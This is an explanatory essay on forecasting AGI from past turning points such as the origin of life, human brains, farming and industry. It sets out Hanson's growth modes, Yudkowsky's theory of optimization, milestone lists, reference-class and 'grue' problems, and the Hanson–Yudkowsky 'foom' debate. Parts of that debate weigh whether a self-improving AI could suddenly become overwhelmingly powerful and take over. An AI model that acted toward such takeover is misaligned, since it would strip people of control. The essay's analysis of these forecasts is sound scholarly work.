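# Selecting historical events as data points for a forecast: natural selection, brains and AGI

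## What it means to forecast from a few turning points in history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though writers disagree about exactly how much it must be able to do. Many forecasts of AGI start from today's computers and the people who build them. Other forecasters list a few events after which change on Earth sped up, such as the start of natural selection and the appearance of brains, farming and industry, and treat AGI as the next event on the list.

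The argument is that some past events changed the pace of everything after them, and AGI would be another such event, so the earlier ones are evidence about when AGI will come or how fast it will act. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post which says that the world economy has grown in a sequence of distinct modes and, "if history is a guide", may move to a faster one. Ten years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary dialogue in which a sceptic watches the first talking hominids and doubts that much will follow, since nothing like them has happened before. His opponent replies that the first replicator, a chemical pattern that made copies of itself, is a precedent.

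Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, names François Meyer, writing in 1947, as perhaps the first to propose a law of acceleration covering both nature and human history. Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four dates.

A data point is an event on such a list, with its date and usually some measured quantity. The series is the whole list. The selection rule is the test for including an event, and authors do not always state it.

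### Three selection rules

Yudkowsky picks events that changed how search works. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints a 2008 blog debate, he uses "optimization" to mean a search that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. For example, very few of the ways to put a car's parts together produce something that drives. Before the first replicator, a star that burned longer or brighter passed nothing on to the next star, so every search began from scratch, whereas natural selection built on its own successes. Human brains changed search again, because a programmer can design in an afternoon the sort of intricate machine that evolution needs millions of years to produce. By this criterion, an AI able to rewrite its own design would be the next such event, because the system doing the searching would be improving itself.

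Hanson picks jumps in growth rate as his data points. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which some quantity doubles at a roughly fixed interval, and counts an event when a much faster mode takes over from a slower one. For the human era the quantity is world product, the total output of the world economy, and *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes its history with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Hanson says in the 2008 debate that his account is largely agnostic about what caused each takeover.

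A third group collects the events that seem most important and looks at how fast they follow one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the forecaster Theodore Modis and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov have each drawn up such a milestone list. The contents pages of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divide history into six epochs that run from physics and chemistry through biology, brains and technology to a merger of technology with human intelligence and beyond. Kurzweil's graphs use a finer list of what he calls paradigm shifts. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) describes Panov's list as running from the onset of life to the information revolution. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives the newest list, which has fourteen entries between the domestication of fire and artificial intelligence.

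The same episode can qualify under one rule and hardly register under another. Farming is one of Hanson's modes. On Modis's list it shares an entry with the first cities. Yudkowsky said that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought about major innovations. AI itself has no fixed place either. Hanson's series ends with industry, and whatever comes next is still to come; Modis counts AI as a milestone already reached, and in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* he rates its importance as comparable to that of the Internet. (He means AI as it exists, in one entry with big data and social media, which is a lower bar than AGI.)

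### When, how large, how sudden

A forecaster may use a series of past events to predict whether there will be another, when it will come, how large a change it will make, and how sudden that change will be. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions doesn't necessarily help answer the others. For example, someone who has watched a bus stop for a week knows roughly when the next bus is due but may have no idea how full it will be.

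*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on Hanson's blog, uses separate assumptions to forecast the date, size and suddenness of the next jump in growth. The date comes from assuming that the present growth mode will last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did, and the size from assuming that the doubling time will shrink by about the same factor as before. The suddenness comes from assuming that the changeover will be as sharp as past ones, each of which took less time than a single doubling under the old mode. All three forecasts presuppose that another jump is coming. A reader could accept the assumption about size but reject the one about the date, for instance because they think the earlier modes lasted for similar numbers of doublings only by accident.

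Yudkowsky's comparison is much narrower. He compared self-improving AI to the dawn of life only on the question "How large an event?" and said that the comparison did not license any extrapolation. No date follows from it, and he did not claim one. Modis does not measure size and timing separately. He assumes that all fourteen milestones on his list are equally important, and he defines importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next event. He therefore calculates the added complexity from the gap alone, so a shorter gap automatically gives a larger jump in complexity.

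A series of growth jumps can suggest that another jump is due without indicating that AGI will cause it. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that neither he nor Yudkowsky had claimed that full AGI would be the next big innovation. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* considers feedback loops, processes whose results speed up the process itself. For example, denser cities produce more inventions, some of which allow taller buildings and denser cities. There may be millions of such loops, but there have been only about five jumps in all of history, so being able to imagine a loop is a poor reason to expect it to cause the next one. The post then gives a separate, economic argument for machines that replace human workers, which is that factories can already produce equipment quickly and the slow supply of workers is what limits growth. That argument does not depend on the series of past jumps.

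### Outside view and inside view

Suppose a couple want to predict how long it will take to put in a new kitchen. They can list the jobs (ripping out the old units, plumbing, wiring, tiling), guess a time for each and add them up. This is the inside view, which predicts a case by reasoning about its own parts and causes. Or they can ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took and expect something similar, without considering the separate jobs. This is the outside view. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the new one to predict it, and the share of them that ran late is a base rate.

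Roodman takes the distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that adding an outside view to an inside view improves accuracy. The couple still have to choose a class of past cases. They could use ten kitchens on the same street, all building work in old houses, or everything they have ever tried to finish on time, and each class may well give a different answer.

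Inside and outside views can also give different forecasts of economic growth. Roodman's inside view is that the world economy will slow down, because population growth is slowing and countries that grow very fast are mostly catching up with richer ones. For his outside view, he sets those reasons aside and looks at the very long record, in which the growth rate has itself risen. A forecaster who predicts the effects of AGI from farming and industry is also taking an outside view, based on a reference class of perhaps four or five events.

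Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong inside view from a weak one. The strong inside view applies when every part of a problem can be predicted precisely, as when engineers plot the path of the first moon rocket before any launch. The weak inside view is for new situations whose causes can only be understood roughly. It yields loose, qualitative conclusions, and only on points where one side has much stronger support. For example, he would conclude that progress should speed up if the engineers think a million times faster, but he would not estimate a doubling time.

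Extrapolation means extending a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. A girl who has grown six centimetres a year since she was five will probably grow about six centimetres next year. Extending the line for thirty years would make her about three metres tall. The line fits her past heights, but it describes only the result of her bones growing and includes no information about when they will stop.

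### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Money in a savings account at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially. If it doubles in the first ten years, it doubles again in the next ten, and so on. The balance gets very large, but it is finite on any given date.

Now suppose that the bank raises the interest rate in proportion to the balance. The first doubling again takes ten years. By then the rate is twice as high, so the second doubling takes five years, the third takes two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Its rate rises with size, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date.

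Roodman writes the two cases as equations that differ in one exponent. With y for the size of the growing thing, t for time and s for a positive constant, exponential growth is

dy/dt = s·y

and hyperbolic growth is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than zero.

The growth rate is s in the exponential case and s·y^B in the hyperbolic case, where it rises with y. The bank with the rising interest rate is the case B = 1, which has the solution y = 1/(s·(T − t)), where T is the singularity date. As t approaches T, the divisor approaches zero and y grows without limit. Korotayev complains that Kurzweil calls the acceleration of history exponential while predicting a singularity, because an exponential function does not have one.

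Hanson's model combines exponential growth within each growth mode with jumps in the growth rate between modes. Roodman remarks that if the jumps continued, the sequence as a whole would also end in a singularity.

Most graphs of these series have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, and Hanson's modes appear as straight stretches that get steeper at each transition.

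Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and time is counted backwards from a singularity date. The period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date gets as much space as the period from ten years to one year before it, so a few recent decades can take up as much space as most of prehistory. Large departures from the line also look small. In Roodman's graph of world product, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations".

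### From a list of events to a forecast

The forecaster begins by choosing events. Modis says he looked for widely acknowledged transformations that expanded the scale or diversity of human interactions. Because any such choice is subjective, he says, he checked his against the opinions of Nobel laureates and other well-known scientists. A forecaster can cherry-pick at this stage, knowingly or not, by choosing cases because they fit the pattern they will later support.

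A forecaster then has to date and measure the events, few of which happened on a particular day. Modis gives a single date to an entry that covers electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. Hanson needs a figure for world output in periods from which no accounts survive. He explains in an earlier draft of his 2000 paper that he started with a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined standard estimates of world product to older estimates of population, and then changed it to reflect newer estimates of prehistoric population. The milestone lists have no comparable quantity, so Panov plotted the frequency of events, which is one divided by the number of years until the next event.

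Then the forecaster fits a pattern. Meyer's four dates, 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE, are few enough to do this by hand. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, and each gap is roughly two fifths of the one before. That ratio is a fitted pattern, and it rests on two divisions. (The arithmetic is only for illustration. Meyer's own explanation, Roodman reports, was a riff on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.)

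Usually more than one curve will fit the points. A logistic curve, for example, rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, like the number of people in a school who have caught a cold. During the steep part, it is hard to tell apart from a curve that will never level off. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's original series could be the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. Modis preferred the logistic curve.

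Projecting the next upswing is mechanical. Adding two fifths of Meyer's last gap to 1750 puts it early in the twenty-first century. Repeating the step shrinks the gaps so quickly that infinitely many upswings fall before a finite date, so the four dates and one ratio already imply a singularity.

Finally, the forecaster has to decide how far to trust the projection, which the fitting procedure does not determine. Hanson writes in his abstract that his series "weakly suggests" a new growth mode. Modis calls his milestones a heuristic indicator and not a precise measure. Yudkowsky would not bet against someone who extended a steady trend in computing by a few years, but he objects to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers produced the trend and other minds would do the engineering after that point. Roodman wants an outside view mainly for the friction it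 creates with the inside view, and he does not presume that it should override the inside view.

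## The argument from natural selection and brains to AGI

In his posts from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky describes a mechanism for each break in the history of search, and his forecast depends on those mechanisms much more than on the dates.

### How cumulative search began

According to *The First World Takeover*, the chance of coming across a given kind of thing before life began depended on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars are common because they last a long time. Intricate things were very rare, and Yudkowsky measures their rarity in bits of optimization, each of which halves the odds. An observer would have to look at roughly a trillion things to find one with forty bits. Something with a thousand bits would probably not exist anywhere in the universe.

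Even then, some things made others more likely. Stars led to planets, and planets led to pools in which complicated chemicals could form. But no process repeatedly took something good, tried things close to it and kept whatever was better. The first replicator started such a process. Yudkowsky supposes that it had one chance in 10^30 of forming and then made 10^10 copies of itself. The copying alone would raise the odds of finding that pattern to one in 10^20. The copying errors mattered far more, because a few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and their descendants made new errors.

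He insists that the amount of living matter is irrelevant. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed more than all the copies of the first replicator. If someone had replaced the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the mass of life would have fallen, but life would have jumped ahead by billions of years, because those cells contain the results of the search.

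Yudkowsky claims that nobody could have predicted this break by extending earlier trends. An observer would have needed to work out what copying with errors leads to, and he does not claim he would have managed this himself. Hanson agreed with almost all of this part of the story, but he thought life probably began before the Earth formed.

### Why human brains count and animal brains do not

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky treats the appearance of brains as a rather small change, which a short summary of his history as natural selection, brains and AI would miss. A cat learns things during its life, but they are lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Unlike natural selection, animal brains could neither design a wide range of things nor build on earlier designs. Yudkowsky counts a break only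 when humans could do both, by passing on skills through language and writing. This changes the date of the break considerably, since Hanson puts animal brains at about 600 million years ago and humans at about two million.

*Surprised by Brains* tries to show how unlikely this would have looked in advance. The character who believes in hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) boldly guesses that in a billion years they will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. He thinks brains will be faster than natural selection because of abstraction. A brain can use how well one design works as a clue to how well untried designs would work, so it can skip most of the tests that natural selection has to run. The sceptic then asks why only hominids should take off, since chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids and so ought to be 95% as good at trading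 ideas. The believer suggests several reasons, including learning that compounds during childhood and a threshold in thinking that a species can't reach if one part is missing, but he admits that the reasons are hard to separate.

This dialogue is a good answer to someone who rules out an event because nothing like it has happened before. However, Yudkowsky knew the outcome when he wrote it. He could have written the same dialogue about the first beaver dam, with an equally confident believer, and the sceptic would have been right. The sceptic's rule failed at least once, but estimating how often it fails would require a list of the promising novelties that came to nothing.

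### An AI that can change everything about itself

The step from humans to AI depends on distinguishing the object level, which is whatever a process improves, from the meta level, which is the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, which are immensely complicated, but the process remained quite simple. Organisms mutate and reproduce, and some do better than others. Occasionally one of its products changed the process. Yudkowsky's standard example is sex, which allowed selection to recombine the genes of two parents. But the process stayed the same for most of the history of life, so he calls it a protected level. Human brains are protected in the same way. Science has improved how people think, but scientists have the same brain parts as the first farmers.

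An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would not have a protected level of this kind. In a comment, Yudkowsky explains the difference with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed covers the same distance every hour. If x is the distance and k is a constant, then

dx/dt = k

and the graph is a straight line. Now suppose that the wheelbarrow's speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. Then

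dx/dt = k·x

and the graph is an exponential curve. If x stands for ability, the first equation describes a steady process that improves a mind from outside, and the second describes a mind whose own ability does the improving. Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself.

The wheelbarrow example gives no value for k, and if k is small, each doubling could take centuries. The example also assumes that improvements do not get harder. If the difficulty rose in proportion to x, it would cancel the extra ability, and the graph would be a straight line again. Yudkowsky expects that a weak AI would get stuck, as a chimpanzee would if told to rewrite its own brain, and that an AI above some threshold would improve very quickly. He answers the worry about difficulty by pointing to hominid evolution, where natural selection pressed at a roughly constant rate and progress doesn't seem to have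 slowed down.

He admits that this is "mere analogic reasoning", and he refuses to give one forecast for every possible innovation. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would start doubling every seven years or so. But he sees no reason to apply the same figure to an AI that redesigns itself.

Partial versions of self-improvement have already occurred, and their effects were mild. Hanson's example is the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which uses its own chips to design faster ones but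 whose growth has still slowed.

Yudkowsky was amazed that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI, because a mouse doesn't change the user's brain. That distinction is fair, but if it rules out Engelbart and Intel as examples, it also rules out everything else in human history, and he has no past example of the process he is predicting.

### AGI is not a data point

AGI can't be evidence for a forecast of AGI, which is easy to forget when someone writes "natural selection, human intelligence, AI" as a list of three. Without AI, Yudkowsky has two cases, or three if animal brains count.

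Two cases have only one gap between them. In the debate, Hanson dates the first cells to about 3.8 billion years ago and humans to about two million years ago, so the gap is about 3.8 billion years and there is nothing to compare it with. If a forecaster adds AGI in 2050, there is a second gap of about two million years. It is about 1,900 times shorter than the first, so history seems to be speeding up enormously. But if the forecaster put AGI a million years in the future, the second gap would still be more than 1,200 times shorter. The pattern would look much the same with either date, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

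Adding animal brains gives two gaps, of about 3.2 billion and 600 million years. The later gap is a little less than a fifth of the earlier one. If the next gap shrank by the same factor, the next break would come about 110 million years from now. Yudkowsky doesn't do this arithmetic and would presumably not take it seriously, but it shows that nobody can get a date in this century from his cases, even with animal brains added.

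This fits his own disclaimer, in a comment on Hanson's post *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, that the dawn of life is a guide only to how large an event AI would be. He also explains there why he would not extrapolate. The dawn of life resembled no earlier event, so nobody could have predicted it by similarity, but someone could have predicted it from the behaviour of atoms, which acted as they always had. He thinks AI is similar, a new arrangement of parts that people can partly understand.

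Even the comparison of size needs further support. The first replicator was unprecedented and a self-improving AI would be too, but so are most inventions, so novelty alone is not a reason to expect a large event. The reason is the claim that an AI would change the search process itself, which comes from the causal argument. The history shows that sharp breaks are possible, since at least two have occurred, so it is a mistake to dismiss another merely because recent trends have been smooth.

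It does not add a rate, because that would require a count of the occasions when a break might have happened but did not, and nobody has one. There is also a selection effect, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists among the problems in estimating how hard it was for intelligence to evolve: on planets where it never evolved, there is nobody to notice. So anyone who can think about the question will find the origins of life and intelligence in their own past, however rare those events are in the universe.

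### Hanson's objection from the historical record

Hanson treats the theory as testable against the historical record. In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, he reasons that if changes to the meta level matter most, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest accelerations. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought the next largest, and everything else much smaller ones.

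Hanson lists the main dramatic events in the fossil record as the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and multicellular animals. He says that perhaps two of the five belong in Yudkowsky's second rank and none in the first, and that the beginning of human culture is hardly noticeable in comparison. He grants that the fossil record is poor, but the evidence about humans is better. In that evidence, the arrival of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory suggests that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most.

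Hanson also thinks the theory gets the causes wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers. Scientific thinking arose in many times and places without producing an industrial revolution. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough.

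Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his posts. He suggested that farming mattered to the search because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and because the surplus fed cities and specialists, who then invented writing. In *Observing Optimization* he denies that growth in numbers measures what he is interested in. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy would replace the old wolves. There would then be fewer wolves, even though natural selection had found a better design.

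His next post, *Life's Story Continues*, divides the speed of a search into three factors: how good the nearby possibilities are, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. An innovation can be enormous without changing the meta level if it opens up good possibilities, as bodies made of specialised cells did. Sex did change the meta level. Cells and DNA are harder to place, and he admits that his categories are already breaking down there. He adds that little happened at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing multicellular animals and the first humans, a period that includes the whole evolution of animal brains.

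This version of the theory is more plausible but harder to test. If three factors can each explain a burst of progress, and nobody can measure them separately in fossils, the theory fits almost any record. Hanson asked in a comment why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta level will bring a speed-up if past changes did not reliably bring one.

Yudkowsky answered that he needed the theory only for easy questions. A biologist can predict that no one will find rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period without being able to predict how fast rabbits evolve. He thought it was similarly easy to predict that self-improvement would not be gradual, since a smooth rise would require the returns to fall within a narrow range. But he did not derive that range from the fossil record, and Hanson did not think the question was easy. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would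 suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

By the end of the exchange, Hanson accepted that meta-level innovations may well be bigger on average. He had already pointed out that being able to change oneself is different from knowing which changes would help.

The two men also disagreed about what lets one competitor pull far ahead. Yudkowsky calls the origin of life a world takeover because the first replicator's descendants had no rivals. Hanson thinks that life and, later, humans gained such huge leads because their rivals could not copy them. Chimpanzees can't acquire human genes by watching humans, for example, whereas hunters can learn farming from their neighbors. If AI projects can copy one another, even a very fast improvement might spread before one project could take over.

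### Humans and chimpanzees

In 2013 Yudkowsky relied less on the number of breaks and more on what happened during one of them. If better brains had become steeply harder to evolve, the later stages of human evolution should have been very slow. But he gives about 3.2 million years for the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and only 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He admits the comparison is crude, since nobody knows how much cleverer hominids became in each period.

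Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with slightly less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would then favor a smaller brain. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain processes information made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

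The argument indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't quantify it. Brains changed in design as well as size, so we can't tell from the fourfold increase in size what size alone would have achieved. Difficult births may have limited head size. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so heads had probably not reached a fixed limit, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent times.

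He also considers whether selection for intelligence became much stronger in hominids. If it did, steady progress might conceal falling returns, just as a factory can keep its output steady by hiring more and more workers. He replies with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size.

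For example, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which would take about 875 generations. If the benefit were only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 0.2% and the time would rise to about 26,000 generations, which is more than half a million years for humans. Evolution could not have got far with nearly useless mutations, so each improvement must have brought a reasonable benefit.

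That benefit is a gain in fitness, though, and may not reflect a similar gain in intelligence. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, someone very slightly cleverer could have many more children. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility and says it should lower the estimate of what better thinking would do for a machine.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so the huge difference between chimpanzees and humans may only reflect the lack of earlier selection for that ability. Similarly, a good long-distance runner who takes up swimming at thirty will probably improve very quickly for a few months, but her progress is a poor guide to how fast someone who has always trained as a swimmer will improve. AI developers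 want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy gains early, and their systems should improve more gradually.

Yudkowsky had accepted that competition among hominids depended increasingly on brains, so he can't easily reject the premise. Christiano's objection greatly weakens the case for a sudden jump, though it does not show that returns to intelligence diminish. The objection depends on developers training for the ability that matters. If that ability is redesigning AI systems, and developers neglected it until late, they might see the same kind of jump.

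Vinding objects in a companion essay that the leap from chimpanzees to humans cannot be repeated. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, while chimpanzees have neither. Going from none to some can happen only once, and after that there can only be more. He adds that this step came long after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but no one could teach them. On this view, much of the difference lies in culture, so a better individual brain would not produce a similar leap by itself. Yudkowsky also lists this as a problem in his 2013 report, where he asks how much of the difference came from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain from accumulating knowledge.

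Vinding is right that cumulative culture can't begin twice, but something else might begin. Someone who saw the first replicator could have correctly said that replication would never be new again, and still have been surprised by language. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that redesigns itself would be another first, while Vinding thinks it would continue an old process, since people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones.

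### How the 2008 positions look now

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the debate's predictions with what had happened since. "Foom" is the debate's word for an AI that improves itself very quickly and leaves everyone else behind. The paper concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, though the result depends on how much weight each prediction gets.

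Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson considered promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains, which looks correct so far. According to the review, Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements in one system would help others. For example, a better version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, would help with both speech and image recognition. This supports his view that innovations leak between competitors.

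Readers disputed some of these judgements in the comments. One argued that language models still can't exchange what they have learned, except by training on each other's outputs. Another thought Yudkowsky was more accurate about how soon AI would come and how general it would be, while Hanson was more accurate about the importance of computing power and massive investment.

The evolutionary argument was least accurate about computing power. Yudkowsky had concluded, partly from the history of the human brain, that better algorithms would matter much more than more hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. But between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, and according to the review this was nearly always crucial to their improvement. Yudkowsky later blamed the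 researchers' limitations, arguing that cleverer researchers could have managed with less. He may be right, but a forecaster who had relied on his reading of hominid brains would not have expected computing power to matter so much in that decade.

The evidence about generality is more mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Hanson thought the result was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow systems could improve quickly. GPT-4, which is far less narrow, learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written.

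Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3, an earlier language model, had a simpler design and generalized more widely than he had argued in the debate. In his words, "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". The review could not find the specific argument he remembered making, although he did predict that human-level AI would work across many domains. If his account is right, he underestimated how far simple systems would generalize, and Hanson underestimated it more. That supports his view on generality, but GPT-3 did not become general by redesigning itself. The review was written when GPT-4 was among the most capable models and people still did most of the research that produced its successors, so its scores do not test what happens when an AI takes over that work.

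## Which events belong in the same series

A forecaster who puts farming and AGI in one series assumes they are alike in a way that matters for the forecast. But any two events are alike in some ways, and someone who picks a different similarity will get a different series and often a different forecast.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using the island of Madeira as an example. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, since most Englishmen do not have tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman who does. A doctor who goes by the figure for Englishmen would conclude that Madeira will probably harm him, while one who goes by the figure for people with tuberculosis would conclude that it will probably help him.

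The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if such statistics existed for them. The doctor could narrow the class further to Englishmen of fifty with consumption, and then to those who smoke. With each step, the people in the class resemble John Smith more closely, but there are fewer of them, until the class contains only him.

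AGI is especially hard to assign to one class of events. If it is another jump in growth like farming and industry, the statistics that Hanson cites point to a world economy that doubles every week to a month. If it is another computer tool for making better tools, like Engelbart's, a forecaster should expect it to be useful but not to take over. If it is another general technology like electricity, it may take decades to spread. AGI could belong to all these classes at once. The class that fits it most closely is machines that redesign themselves without human help, and there are no past examples of those.

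In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that this problem affects all the main accounts of probability, though philosophers often treat it as a problem only for frequentists, who define an event's probability as its share of some class of cases. Take the view that a probability is how strongly someone believes something. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the theory doesn't help the doctor decide what to believe about John Smith. If his beliefs ought to follow the statistics, he has to decide which statistics. Hájek accepts that some versions of each account avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Devanesan applies this argument to medicine, in reply to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients.

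Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability conditional. John Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and the two do not conflict. Hájek concedes that the doctor still has to choose which probability to act on. A forecast from Hanson's growth modes is also conditional. It gives the likely speed-up if the next event belongs in the same series as farming and industry, and the forecaster needs some other reason to think that it does.

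According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, even though they can't solve it for any single case. A hospital, for example, can compare thousands of predictions with what happened to its patients, and can check them separately for smokers, old people and poor people. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI can't do this, because they have only one case and don't yet know its outcome.

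### Green and grue

Even when everyone agrees on the class, someone has to decide which of its features will carry over to the next case. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that past cases can't settle this by themselves. He invented a colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a chosen date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The same emeralds therefore seem to support two predictions about an emerald first examined in 2041, that it will be green because the others were green, and that it will be blue because the others were grue.

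Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why not, because "green" and "grue" both fit all the evidence. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that past cases of it support predictions about future ones, and said that "grue" was not. He claimed that without a test to tell the two kinds of word apart, any set of data could confirm any prediction. Goodman only gave examples, but *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction* (Becker, 1977) gives a general argument for the claim. The basic method is to define a word that covers everything observed so far and whatever the forecaster would like to happen next.

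Goodman's own test was entrenchment, which favors "green" over "grue" because people have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any. Several philosophers think this test is inadequate. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* rejects it as a solution to the riddle, and Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that knowing which words are entrenched is no easier than knowing which classes matter in nature.

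Ordinary descriptions can cause the same trouble as "grue". For most of history, societies that produced more food had more people, and more people came up with more ideas. We could describe the result as growth that speeds up, or as growth that speeds up as long as extra output leads to extra people. Both descriptions fit the very long record up to about 1950 reasonably well. The first predicts further acceleration, but the second predicts it only if something else takes the place of the extra people, because families in rich countries now have fewer children. The figures up to 1950 can't show which description to project, so anyone who prefers the second has to give another reason. The obvious one is a claim about what caused the acceleration.

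### The argument about the hammer

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to choose such descriptions. Yudkowsky had contrasted surface analogies with reasoning about deep causes. Hanson rejects this contrast in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest, and which details to keep depends on the question. To calculate how much energy a hammer delivers, he needs its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost to recoil. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, he needs its texture and colours. To predict who will be holding it, he needs to know who owns it and whom they know.

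Whether two things are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer and a mask might have much the same texture and colouring, which matters to someone decorating a room but not to someone packing a toolkit. Hanson argues that the creation of machine minds will differ in its details from everything before it but may still resemble earlier events in the respects that matter for a forecast. He thinks research on innovation and economic growth has identified those respects, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar when described in the terms of that research.

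Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* He argued that an abstraction is never neutral, because it draws a boundary around things that someone intends to group together when making predictions. Hanson calls farming, industry, the arrival of humans and a future AI all "singularities", and Yudkowsky thinks this choice of word is almost the whole argument.

Yudkowsky describes two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that other humans died when they drank it. The other is to work out what hemlock will do to Socrates from how its poison acts on the junction between nerves and muscles. A chemist could make the second prediction without having heard of a poisoning. Yudkowsky wants to know which kind of reasoning produced a boundary before he relies on it.

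Hanson had said that how inconvenient a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replies that a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume but would be a great nuisance to carry. Everybody agrees that shape matters too once someone mentions the pin, because they can imagine trying to fit it in, so they were already relying on a rough picture of causes. Yudkowsky also points out that in all his examples Hanson examines the hammer's own properties and never learns something new about it by grouping it with other objects. The examples therefore lend little support to a prediction about AI that comes from grouping it with farming.

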